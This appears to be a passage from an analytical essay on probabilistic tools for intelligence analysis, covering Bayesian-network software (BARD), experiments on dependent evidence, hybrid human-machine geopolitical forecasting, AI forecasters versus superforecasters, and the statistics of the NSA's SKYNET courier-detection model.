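4. They fill in the probability tables, using either percentages or the standard phrases of American intelligence reports, in which "very likely" means 80 to 95%.
5. They enter evidence, real or imagined, and check whether the resulting probabilities make sense.
6. They write a report from a template and rate one another's reports from 1 to 10.

At each step, analysts must publish their own attempt before they can see anyone else's. They can then discuss the differences, copy parts of a colleague's work, and go back to revise an earlier step. The private draft is meant to stop the group from settling on the first idea proposed. In the earlier example of the server and the backup, the network had no arrow for a thief who waits for a backup night. An analyst working alone might never think of that arrow, but in a group only one member has to draw it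 for the others to see it.

In a traditional Delphi exercise, a facilitator collects the answers and gives the group a summary between rounds. The developers thought a facilitator would take too long with six steps, so BARD shows analysts each other's work directly. They accept that this may bring back some of the group pressures that Delphi was meant to remove.

BARD also fills gaps in a way that could mislead. If analysts leave a probability blank, it divides the unassigned probability equally among the possible states. In the server example, if the analysts left the 2% chance of an intruder blank, BARD would set it to 50%. The large transfer would then raise the probability of an intruder to 90% instead of the correct 16%. The group can catch this in step 5, when BARD displays the probabilities before any evidence is entered, because anyone who knows the network should see that 50% is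 far too high.

BARD also generates an explanation in English that gives the probabilities before and after the evidence, describes how reliable the sources are, and notes where one item of evidence changes the importance of another. Nicholson and colleagues found these explanations satisfactory on their own problems but had not tested whether the explanations improved anyone's analysis. Korb and colleagues later judged that the tool apparently had little effect in their experiment, and several of the developers began a three-year project to improve it.

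### Two reports on one piece of evidence

Cyberattack, one of the test problems written for CREATE, involves what psychologists call dependent evidence. Two reports agree, but they share a possible source of error, so the second adds less than it seems to. In *Shared Evidence*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2019) studied the same difficulty with a simpler medical problem.

A patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Doctors take several cell samples. A biological marker is present in 90% of samples from people with the disease and 10% of samples from people without it. Laboratory technicians examine the samples and report a marker in 80% of those that contain one and 20% of those that don't. The expected numbers for 1,000 such patients are as follows.

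| Reports received | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive report | 370 | 130 | 74% |
| Two positive reports on the same sample | 290 | 50 | 85% |
| Two positive reports on different samples | 274 | 34 | 89% |

A second technician looking at the same sample can correct the first one's mistake. But if a healthy patient's sample contains the marker, it will mislead them both. The difference between 85% and 89% is small, but it grows with the number of reports. However many technicians find the marker in one sample, the probability of disease cannot exceed 90%, because it would be 90% even if the marker were certain to be there. Ten positive reports on ten different samples would raise it above 99.9%.

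The American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories had much the same structure. It rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. More reports of what he had said added no independent evidence.

The 196 people in the experiment did not account for the shared sample. Their estimates after two reports were about the same whether the technicians had examined one sample or two. They also changed their estimates less than the evidence justified, much as Edwards's participants had with the poker chips.

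People judge dependent evidence better when they can compare it with independent evidence. In *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018), 200 participants considered a plane crash that might have been sabotaged. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, each had a 20% error rate when working alone. Participants compared a case where Bailey had seen Campbell's report before writing her own with one where she had not. When both experts reported sabotage, participants rightly gave more weight to the independent reports. This may be because the question pointed out the difference. An analyst usually sees only one of the two situations, as the participants in the 2019 experiment did.

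The 2018 participants then applied the same rule where it did not hold. In the researchers' example, Bailey reads Campbell's report that there was no sabotage and still reports sabotage. Reading a correct report from Campbell halves her error rate, and reading an incorrect one doubles it. The probability of sabotage is then 60%, compared with 50% if she had not seen his report, so her disagreement is more informative because she has read his work. When the experts disagreed, participants picked the answer implied by their own estimates of Bailey's error rates about as often as chance. The example contradicts the belief that independent evidence is always stronger, which *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes as widespread.

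Dependence is harder to see when information passes through several people. *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (2024) reports three experiments in which participants exchanged judgements over a network. Most participants' conclusions fitted a model that leaves out who had listened to whom.

A Bayesian network handles all of these cases correctly if its arrows are right. In the medical problem, the arrows to both reports should come from the same sample. An analyst who mistakenly gives each report its own sample will get 89% instead of 85%.

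### Twenty-five teams against 58 individuals

IARPA planned to test all four CREATE systems itself, using volunteers who received little compensation. So many volunteers dropped out, on all four systems, that IARPA ended the trial early without any useful data. BARD's developers had expected this and ran their own smaller experiment with paid participants.

Korb and colleagues started with 256 people, recruited mostly through social media and Monash University. They randomly assigned 198 to BARD, in 25 teams, and 58 to work alone with Google's office software, a setup IARPA considered closest to how analysts normally work. The researchers also held online seminars to teach the individuals to solve such problems on paper by counting cases, as in the table above.

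Over five weeks, participants worked on three problems, two of which came in two parts. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for specific observations in the written justification, such as that one source was more reliable than another.

| Problem | Individuals' average score | BARD teams' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 27% | 57% |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 23% | 47% |
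| Kernel Error, part 2 | 18% | 62% |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 10% | 23% |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 19% | 34% |

The researchers measured the advantage with Glass's delta, which divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of the comparison group's scores. It was 1.6 for Smoking and Cancer, 2.2 for Kernel Error, which involves explaining away, and 1.4 for Cyberattack. These are very large effects, and IARPA had asked for 0.25 on a similar scale in the programme's first phase.

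BARD teams still missed about two-thirds or more of the available points on Cyberattack. Korb and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the marking, since people who reason correctly often leave out observations that would have earned points. The scores therefore also depend on how fully people write up their reasoning, and BARD's template prompts them to write it up fully.

The developers wrote the problems and ran the experiment, so they had many chances to favour their own system without meaning to. To guard against this, they registered the design in advance and hired markers who did not know which reports came from BARD. In case the format gave this away, they also disguised some BARD reports as individual ones and vice versa, and found no effect on the marks. Biased marking is therefore unlikely to explain such large differences, but the problems may have suited the software.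 The paper calls them ideal for Bayesian networks.

About half of the participants in each group had dropped out by the final week. The BARD group lost 29% of its members during training, compared with 12% of the individuals. Many of the people who found the software difficult or tedious therefore probably never contributed to a score. Korb and colleagues answer that IARPA meant to offer such tools to analysts who wanted them, and those analysts would be self-selected too. That is a fair defence of BARD as an optional tool, but an agency that wanted to require it would need to know how the people who dropped out would have done.

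### How much came from the network and how much from the group

The comparison of teams with individuals is a more serious weakness. Each BARD team had about five active members on average. Suppose five people with no special software each wrote a report and submitted the best one as a team. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on average. This alone would produce a delta of about 1.2, which is most of the effect on Cyberattack and more than half of the effect on Kernel Error.

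A real team would not always recognise its best report, so it would usually gain less than this by picking one. BARD teams, however, had a facilitator who could adopt the best report or combine several. The facilitator was the member with the highest score on an initial quiz, among those willing and trained to do the job. If the facilitator submitted nothing, the software chose the report with the highest average rating. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that groups with ordinary software would have beaten groups with BARD on these problems. That seems right, but the experiment can't show how much smaller BARD's advantage would have been against such groups.

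Two earlier experiments by the same project tested parts of BARD separately. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020) tested SoloBARD, a version without the group features, on individuals in a London laboratory. The 29 people who used SoloBARD worked on three problems, including Kernel Error and Cyberattack. Another 30 worked in blank Word documents after general training in reasoning with probabilities. SoloBARD users earned 48% of the available points and the others earned 32%, an effect size (delta) of 0.85.

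When the researchers counted only the answers to the explicit questions, SoloBARD users had a larger lead, scoring 48% against 20%, a delta of 1.62. This is good evidence that building the network helped people reach correct answers, beyond any help the template gave them in writing up. But SoloBARD users could spend 3.5 hours on training and the others only 1.5, and the general training was less useful for calculation than the paper methods taught in the later experiment.

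Korb and colleagues take the average delta for BARD teams, 1.7, which was double SoloBARD's, as some evidence that working in groups adds to the benefit of the network. The raw scores make this less convincing, because BARD teams earned 41% of the points, slightly less than individuals with SoloBARD. Their delta was larger mainly because their comparison group earned only 17%, while SoloBARD's earned 32%. The London participants may have been more able, or more motivated because they worked under exam conditions and competed for bonuses of up to £250.

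*Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, by Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues, provides better support for the group exchange. People with a little BARD training drew networks, without probability tables, for two problems. They then reviewed and rated six other networks for each problem, and could revise their own. Their revised networks were closer to the correct one than their first ones, and the networks they rated highest were better still.

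Of the BARD experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether people notice when a model is wrong. It suggests they are better at recognising a good network than at repairing their own. However, participants were led to believe that the six networks came from their own group, when the researchers had collected them earlier from similar people and selected which to show. A real group may have no good network to recognise. None of the BARD experiments measured an error detection rate, because none gave people a finished network with a known fault.

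### Consistent conclusions and true ones

Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator. The network prevents reasoning errors, such as ignoring a base rate, but it cannot show that the beliefs people enter are true.

In the medical problem, for example, two positive reports on different samples gave an 89% probability of disease. If the marker appears in 40% of samples from healthy people, not 10%, the same reports give only 74%. Both networks are consistent, and only data on healthy people could show which one to use. The BARD experiments could not test how well people estimate such figures, because the problems supplied every probability that participants needed. This let the researchers calculate the right answers, but it removed the part of the work where intelligence analysts are most likely to go wrong. Korb and colleagues put the estimation of probabilities first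 among the things still to be tested. BARD does not appear to have been tested since then with working analysts supplying their own figures for real questions.

BARD would have made analysts in 2002 record how much of the case for mobile laboratories depended on Curveball. If they had all trusted him, they would have entered a high reliability for him and reached a wrong conclusion with high confidence. Group discussion can correct a false belief only if someone in the group doubts it. Some CIA officers did doubt Curveball, and a pseudonym might have made it easier for them to object. But when five analysts agree after reading each other's drafts, their opinions are not independent, and a reader who treats them as independent will be too confident.

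Training without software can also make people more consistent. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested 43 trainees on junior, intermediate and senior courses at a Canadian military intelligence school. They had to judge which of two equally large groups, A or B, each of eight strangers belonged to. In one problem, the stranger had an attribute shared by 42% of group A and 2% of group B. The correct probabilities are 95% for A and 5% for B. A common mistake is to answer 42% and 2%, which cannot be right because the two must add up to 100%.

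Mandel then gave a short tutorial on turning percentages into numbers of people and arranging them in a tree, and tested the trainees again on similar problems. The two probabilities added up to 91% on average before the tutorial and 99% after it. Excluding three trainees who had mostly answered 50–50, the share whose answers added up correctly on all eight problems rose from 54% to 83%. The weakest performers improved the most.

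Mandel's study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The second test also came immediately after the training, although Mandel cites earlier experiments in which the benefits of similar training lasted at least five weeks. The school's trainees are closer to BARD's intended users than volunteers from social media are, but the tutorial suits only problems with very few variables. Korb and colleagues taught their comparison group a similar method, and the group still scored poorly.

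Some Canadian intelligence courses adopted the tutorial, but Mandel doubted that Bayes' rule was of much use in everyday analysis, because few assessments rest on evidence with known percentages. He saw more promise in checking whether an analyst's probabilities add up to 100%. An analyst who answers 95% and 5% may have them the wrong way round, but one who answers 42% and 2% has certainly made a mistake. Consistency is also some guide to accuracy. Mandel cites a study in which pooled judgements became substantially more accurate when those of more consistent people were given more weight. Other researchers have used Bayesian networks to pool judgements.

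## Geopolitical forecasts made by people and machines together

The Good Judgment Project, the team that won a forecasting tournament IARPA launched in 2010, collected probability forecasts from thousands of volunteers on questions such as whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, used 694,442 of these forecasts, made by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions. His Bayesian networks did not predict the outcomes better than a carefully weighted average of the forecasts.

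### Bayesian networks against a weighted average

The average used the most recent 72% of the forecasts on each question. It gave more weight to people who had been accurate on earlier questions and to those who updated their forecasts often. A last step, called recalibration, moved the result away from 50%, because averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too cautious. If ten forecasters each have a different piece of evidence that an event is coming, the ten together have reason to be more confident than any one of them, but averaging their probabilities does not reflect this. The formula turns an average of p into:

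p^1.5 ÷ (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5)

An average of 80% becomes 89%, for example, while 50% stays at 50%.

Each network predicted the outcome from up to four facts about a single forecast: the probability the person gave, how far it was from the average, how many days remained, and how accurate the person's earlier forecasts had been. Martin also tested logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability.

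| Method | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Recalibrated weighted average | 0.985 |
| Bayesian network with arrows learned from the data | 0.940 |
| Bayesian network that treats the four facts as unrelated | 0.940 |
| Logistic regression | 0.839 |

Martin suggests two reasons why the networks lost. The average already contained most of what the other facts could add. The networks also required every number to be sorted into a few categories, and reducing the forecasts from 120 levels to 10 lost about 40% of the information they shared with the other variables. The networks were further handicapped because they received only each forecast's distance from the average, not the average itself. If a forecast of 50% is 30 points from the average, the average could be 20% or 80%, which point to opposite outcomes.

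The recalibration formula does not change how the cases are ranked, so it cannot explain the average's high AUC. The average won because it combined many people's forecasts and gave more weight to the better forecasters.

Martin's networks had variables only for facts about the forecasts, not for anything happening in Serbia. A weighted average is hard to beat for that kind of information, so none of this counts against networks like those that BARD's users draw, which have variables for the events themselves.

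### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA next asked whether machine forecasts could improve on crowds of this kind. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that ran from April to November 2019, with 1,085 people and 398 questions. The questions covered subjects such as battle deaths, elections, flu cases, oil prices and cybersecurity breaches. In the trial, 547 participants used SAGE, a system built by a team led from the University of Southern California. The other 538 formed a control group on a separate platform run by IARPA's evaluators.

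The machine forecasts came mainly from ARIMA, a method that extrapolates a series of numbers using recent values and the errors in its own recent forecasts. It doesn't use news or any information about what the numbers represent. SAGE could show an ARIMA forecast for 177 of the questions, whose answers depended on a published series such as an exchange rate. The rules barred the team from adjusting the models by hand, and new data sources sometimes appeared only a few hours before the questions opened.

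The researchers randomly assigned SAGE's users to three groups. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gives and what happens. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5, and a perfect forecast scores 0. To compare easy and hard questions fairly, the researchers rescaled the scores so that each question's average was 0 and negative scores were better than average.

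| What people saw | Average score | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Control: no charts or machine forecasts | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Charts of past data | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| Charts and machine forecasts | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Charts, machine forecasts and tools for adjusting them | 0.002 | −0.508 |

On average, people who saw machine forecasts did no better than the control group. The gain appears only in the right-hand column. Benjamin and colleagues take this as evidence that the machine forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. That column alone is weak evidence, because a group's 25th percentile also improves if its scores become more spread out, and scores were most spread out among people who saw both charts and machine forecasts. An earlier study of SAGE is better evidence because it measured skill separately.

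Participants hardly used the tools for adjusting the forecasts. These tools were meant to reduce algorithm aversion, since people tend to accept a model more readily if they can change it.

The results for the pooled forecasts are more favourable. Benjamin and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.3065 for SAGE's best official method and 0.3398 for the control group's, an improvement of about 10%. But SAGE's method pooled the forecasts of both groups, so it drew on about twice as many people. Applying SAGE's way of weighting people to the control group's forecasts alone produced 31% of the improvement. Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought this to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts produced the remaining 3%.

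The machines' full contribution was probably larger than 3%, because many of SAGE's forecasters had seen the machines' forecasts. On the questions where the strongest model was available, pooled forecasts from people who had seen machine forecasts were 6% better than those from people who had not. Adding the machine's forecasts directly to the pool improved the score by another 2 to 3%. Neither gain was statistically significant by itself.

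Machine forecasts were more useful when there were fewer human forecasters. SAGE's best method gave a machine forecast on a time-series question as much weight as eight people of average skill. When the researchers removed forecasters at random to simulate a crowd spread across more questions, the pool that included machine forecasts lost less accuracy than the pool without them. An agency with hundreds of questions and few analysts would therefore gain more from machine forecasts than one with a large crowd on every question.

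Machines and people also tended to do badly on different questions. The best model was about as accurate as the pooled human forecasts, but the correlation between their scores across questions was only 0.3. A few very bad forecasts worsened the model's average score, and many of these came from faulty data rather than faulty modelling. The OECD and OPEC, for instance, revise their past figures when they publish new ones.

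Late in the trial, the team trained a random forest to predict which machine forecasts would fail. Its AUC was 0.69 for identifying forecasts that were clearly worse than giving every answer the same probability. This is a weak filter, but Benjamin and colleagues thought it might have been good enough to use if the trial had continued.

### How forecasters treated bad machine forecasts

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, studied an earlier version of SAGE, with unpaid volunteers and questions from 2018. One group saw charts of past data and the other saw the same charts with an ARIMA forecast added. The researchers assumed that people who saw the machine forecast combined it with their own view as follows:

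final forecast = α × own view + (1 − α) × machine forecast

They estimated people's own views from the group that saw no machine forecast, then found the weight on those views (α) that best fitted the other group's answers. This weight averaged 0.86, so people gave the machine forecast a weight of only 14%. Someone who would have said 60% alone but saw a machine forecast of 90% would typically have said 64%.

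Such a low weight limits the harm from a bad forecast and the benefit from a good one equally. If people were detecting the machine's errors, they would give it less weight when it was wrong. The researchers used 126 other questions to divide people into a more skilled and a less skilled half, and compared the machine with people who had not seen its forecasts. The more skilled half gave the machine a weight of about 20% when it was unusually good relative to people and 11% when it was unusually bad (one standard deviation either way). Among the less skilled, the weight hardly changed.

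People also gave the machine's forecast more weight when it leaned the same way as their own, but more strongly. The study's estimates imply these weights for questions that were otherwise average.

| | More skilled | Less skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Machine did not strengthen the existing view | 15% | 7% |
| Machine strengthened the existing view | 20% | 15% |

The less skilled half of the forecasters gave the machine twice as much weight when it agreed with them. In simulations based on these estimates, this habit was harmful mainly when the machine forecast was poor, because a poor forecast that agrees with a person makes a mistaken view more extreme. An analyst who consults a Bayesian network or a random forest only for reassurance runs the same risk.

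Abeliuk and colleagues could not tell whether people ignored the machine because they distrusted it or because they were sure of themselves. They inferred the weights for groups, not individuals, so the study does not show how often people detected the model's errors. It suggests that skilled forecasters can partly sense when a simple statistical model is going wrong, even when they see little more than a line on a chart.

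Another experiment deliberately supplied bad advice, this time from a language model. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to estimate six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Some had an assistant instructed to follow good forecasting practice, while others had one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

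When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the bad one overestimated arrivals by sea by 471% and the good one by 20%. Yet the bad assistant's users had an average error of 0.64 on the study's scale, compared with 0.68 for the good assistant's users and 0.89 for the control group. The question about Bitcoin accounted for much of this result. Without it, the average error was 0.47 for the bad assistant's users, 0.40 for the good assistant's users and 0.67 for the control group, and the difference between the two assistants was significant.

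Schoenegger and colleagues compared final answers between groups, which doesn't show how many people noticed a particular error in the bad advice. On the number of commercial flights worldwide on one day, the bad assistant's estimate was 46% too high, but its users did better than either of the other groups. Most people have no idea what that number is, and even a poor estimate gives them a rough idea of its size. On arrivals by sea, where the bad assistant was wildly wrong, its users did about as well as the control group and much worse than those with the good assistant.

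Training may improve forecasters' accuracy. In the 2019 trial, the researchers randomly assigned some SAGE users to about half an hour of instruction in reasoning with probabilities, how the models worked, and the dangers of trusting them too much or too little. Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones by 0.56 standard deviations, a moderate effect but much larger than any effect of displaying the machine forecasts. Because the course mixed general advice with advice about models, the result doesn't show that people became better at recognising a bad model.

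### The hybrid confirmation tree

Another approach is to have people answer before they know what the machine thinks. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a rule for yes-or-no questions:

1. A person and a machine answer separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers, and that answer is final.

Suppose each person is right with probability H and the machine with probability M, and their errors are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways:

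- The first person and the machine are both right: H × M
- The first person is right, the machine is wrong, and the second person is right: H × (1 − M) × H
- The first person is wrong, the machine is right, and the second person is right: (1 − H) × M × H

The team's accuracy is the sum of these. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the sum is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%. The rule starts with one person and adds a second in the 38% of cases where the first person and the machine disagree, so it uses 1.38 people per case on average. A majority vote of three people, in which the third votes only to break a tie, is right 78.4% of the time and uses 2.42 people on average.

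The team overrules the machine only if both people disagree with it. It therefore catches H² of the machine's errors, or 49% in this example, and rejects (1 − H)² of its correct answers, or 9%. In 1,000 cases, the team catches 98 of the machine's 200 errors and rejects 72 of its 800 correct answers, a net gain of 26 over the machine alone. If the machine were right more than about 84.5% of the time, the same two people would reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

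The calculation changes when people and machines make the same mistakes, perhaps because they rely on the same misleading report. Berger and colleagues model this by having the machine and the second person sometimes copy the first person's answer, while keeping everyone's overall accuracy the same. If each copies half the time, the results for 1,000 cases are as follows.

| First person and machine | Cases, independent errors | Final answer right | Cases, shared errors | Final answer right |
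|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 560 | 665 | 665 |
| Only the person right | 140 | 98 | 35 | 30 |
| Only the machine right | 240 | 168 | 135 | 47 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 | 165 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 826 | 1,000 | 742 |

Accuracy falls to 74.2%, below that of the machine alone, and the error detection rate falls from 49% to 15%. Agreement also stops being informative. When errors are independent, an answer on which the person and the machine agree is right 90% of the time. When errors are shared, it is right 80% of the time, no more often than the machine's answer alone, and nobody checks it again.

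Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing sets of human and machine answers, two of them geopolitical. One contained 52 yes-or-no questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, answered by 111 people who had not seen machine forecasts. The other had 422 questions from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability, with answers from 500 members of the public and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model released in 2024.

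On the competition's questions, the rule beat a three-person majority by about 10 percentage points and needed 28% fewer human judgements. On ForecastBench's questions, it beat the majority by 4.5 points. But the machine alone did better than the rule in all six sets. One reason is that in the competition data, people's answers were much more like one another's than like the machine's, so the second person often repeated the first one's mistake.

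The main argument for the rule is therefore about responsibility. Where law or policy requires a person to approve each decision, the rule is a simple way to get that approval. It also prevents automation bias in the first judgement, because the machine's answer is still hidden. An agency can choose which errors to risk by setting how readily the machine answers "yes". One person's "yes" is nearly always enough to raise a warning if the machine answers "yes" at the slightest sign of an attack, but both people usually have to agree if it does so only when it is almost certain.

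The rule uses only the model's answer, not an explanation, so it would work unchanged with a Bayesian network or a random forest. A second person who could inspect the model's explanation might settle disagreements better than one who only votes, but Berger and colleagues did not test this.

### Machines that forecast as well as the best people

The machines in the 2019 trial could only project past trends forward. By late 2026, systems built on language models could forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters. They search for news, break a question into parts, and often combine the answers of several models. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting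 tournaments. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often concern one-off events.

The superforecasters' answers dated from 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a human record that ends in 2024. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

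A contest in which people and machines answer at the same time avoids this problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. People still took the top four individual places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the firms that build AI forecasting systems, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such systems held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus contest in August 2026.

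Some of that skill may come from people. On market questions, ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price, which pools the judgements of everyone who has placed a bet. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten the price they were given. The superforecasters' median forecast had not either.

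In a confirmation tree, two people can improve on a machine that is better than either of them, provided that they are accurate enough and everyone's errors are independent. If the machine is right 90% of the time, adding two people who are each right 80% of the time raises the team's accuracy to 92.8%, while adding two who are each right 70% of the time lowers it to 86.8%. Independent errors may be less likely than they were in 2019, because a language model draws on much of the same news as an analyst. In Berger's ForecastBench data, however, people still agreed with the machine less than they agreed with each other.

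An ordinary analyst who overrules one of these systems on a typical tournament question will therefore probably make the forecast worse. The analyst's advantage is more likely to come from information the system lacks, such as a secret source or a reason to doubt a published one. Tournament questions also have clear answers that arrive within months, and include few of the rare surprises that make warning methods hard to test.

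*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI. These forecasts estimate how one event would change the chance of another, as in the Israeli experiment of 1975. Policymakers often need them most, and Bayesian networks are designed to produce them.

### Explaining a model's assessment to a minister

Senior decision-makers seldom have time to examine a model themselves. In 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study of how to present AI-based assessments to these decision-makers. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the prime minister and other senior ministers, commissioned the study.

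The researchers concluded that analysts who did not use AI would risk missing things, and that their assessments could lose authority as a result. They also concluded that AI adds to the uncertainty in intelligence work and makes it harder to explain. They recommended presenting the information in layers, with an assessment that readers without technical training can understand and details of the system's performance and limitations available to anyone who asks. They also proposed standard terms for uncertainty that comes from AI, training for analysts and decision-makers, short expert briefings before important decisions that depend heavily on AI, and a formal accreditation scheme for the systems.

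Layering leaves most of the checking to the analysts, since a minister who reads only the top layer cannot tell a good machine forecast from a bad one. This is probably realistic, because Allon and his director-general made little use of even a short list of probabilities. Accreditation would give ministers some assurance about a system's general performance, but SAGE's models were respectable on average and still produced a few terrible forecasts. The study drew on research with officials across government, so it is better evidence of what they want to be told than of whether that information improves their decisions. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, said when it was published that the government would carefully consider the findings.

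## SKYNET, the NSA's random forest for finding couriers

Unlike forecasters, an agency searching for people in hiding often never learns whether its predictions were right, so it needs another way to judge its model. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had this problem when it looked for al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan. Al-Qaeda's leaders sent messages by hand because they distrusted phones, and the CIA had found Osama bin Laden in 2011 by tracking a courier. The NSA's slide deck *SKYNET* (2012) describes a trial of a random forest for finding more couriers. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides, and the news site The Intercept (2015) published them.

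### Seven couriers and 55 million phone numbers

The NSA worked from metadata, which records when a phone makes or receives calls, with which numbers and through which cell towers, but not what people say. It had metadata for about 55 million numbers seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The researchers calculated 80 features of each number's calls and travel. Known couriers, for example, connected to more cell towers than typical users did. The forest did not use contact with known suspects, so it could in principle find a courier who had never called one.

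The researchers had only seven examples of couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM card's identity. They tested the forest by holding out one at a time:

1. Remove one courier from the data.
2. Train the forest to tell the other six from 100,000 random Pakistani numbers, assumed not to be couriers.
3. See how the removed courier scores against random numbers.
4. Repeat this for each of the seven.

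The assumption in step 2 is reasonable. If 100 of the 55 million numbers belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would usually contain none of them.

The researchers compared methods at the cut-off score that missed half of the couriers. The false alarm rate is the share of randomly chosen phone numbers that scored above that cut-off.

| Method | False alarm rate | Equivalent in 55 million numbers |
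|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest trained on the known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra training numbers | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The extra training numbers came from the NSA's own intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

The forest was clearly much better than the simpler method, but the last figure, 0.008%, is uncertain. The researchers measured it on 100,000 numbers, so it represents only eight phones. Chance alone could put the true count for all 55 million anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The miss rate is even less certain. Finding three or four couriers out of seven is consistent with a forest that would find anywhere from 10% to 90% of similar couriers. Couriers whom the NSA had not yet identified may also have been more careful with their phones than the seven it knew about.

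### What a 0.008% false alarm rate means

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.008%, the forest's precision depends on the base rate, as with network alerts. If there were 100 couriers, the forest would flag 50 of them along with 4,400 other numbers, so about 1 in 90 flagged numbers would belong to a courier.

| Assumed number of couriers | Couriers flagged | Correct flags at 0.18% | Correct flags at 0.008% |
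|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 440 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 90 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |

The likelihood ratio that the CIA's analysts used gives the same answer. The better forest flags 50% of couriers and 0.008% of everyone else, so a flag multiplies the odds that a number belongs to a courier by 6,250. That is extremely strong evidence by the standards of the CIA's trials, but the odds start at 1 to 550,000, so a flag raises them to only 1 to 88.

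Press accounts often misapplied these rates. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* warned that the program could mislabel about 99,000 people. That figure is for the earlier forest, and the later one would have produced 4,400 false alarms. Another press figure, about 15,000, applies the 0.008% rate to Pakistan's whole population, although the forest scored only 55 million phone numbers. The accounts also tended to describe the output as a list of terrorists, but the forest was built to find people whose phone activity resembled that of couriers.

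These totals also assume that the NSA would act against every number above the cut-off. Nothing in the slides suggests that anyone flagged all 4,450 numbers. The researchers used the cut-off to compare methods, and they looked at the top of a ranked list. An analyst with time to check 500 numbers would check the 500 with the highest scores and leave the rest.

How well this works depends on where the couriers are in the ranking. The analyst would find about six of the 50 flagged couriers in the top 500 if they were spread evenly through the 4,450 numbers, but 25 if half of them were near the top. The false alarm rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth. The slides also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives more weight to couriers at the very top. It fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when the researchers added the extra training numbers, which suggests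 that the best-ranked couriers slipped slightly even as the overall false alarm rate improved.

Reviewing only the highest-ranked phone numbers limits how many people are affected, but the analyst would still have 500 numbers to check even if Pakistan had no couriers left. The harm depends on what the agency does next. An hour spent on the wrong phone record does little harm, while long surveillance or an air strike can do grave harm.

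### Measuring success by earlier suspicions

The researchers did not know which of the 55 million were couriers, so they counted how many of the top-ranked numbers were already "tasked", meaning under surveillance. The NSA took the results below, from the slides, as a sign that it was "on the right track".

| | Tasked numbers in the top 500 | Tasked numbers in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.64 | 0.13 |
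| Forest trained on the known couriers | 5 | 1 |
| Forest with extra training numbers | 21 | 6 |

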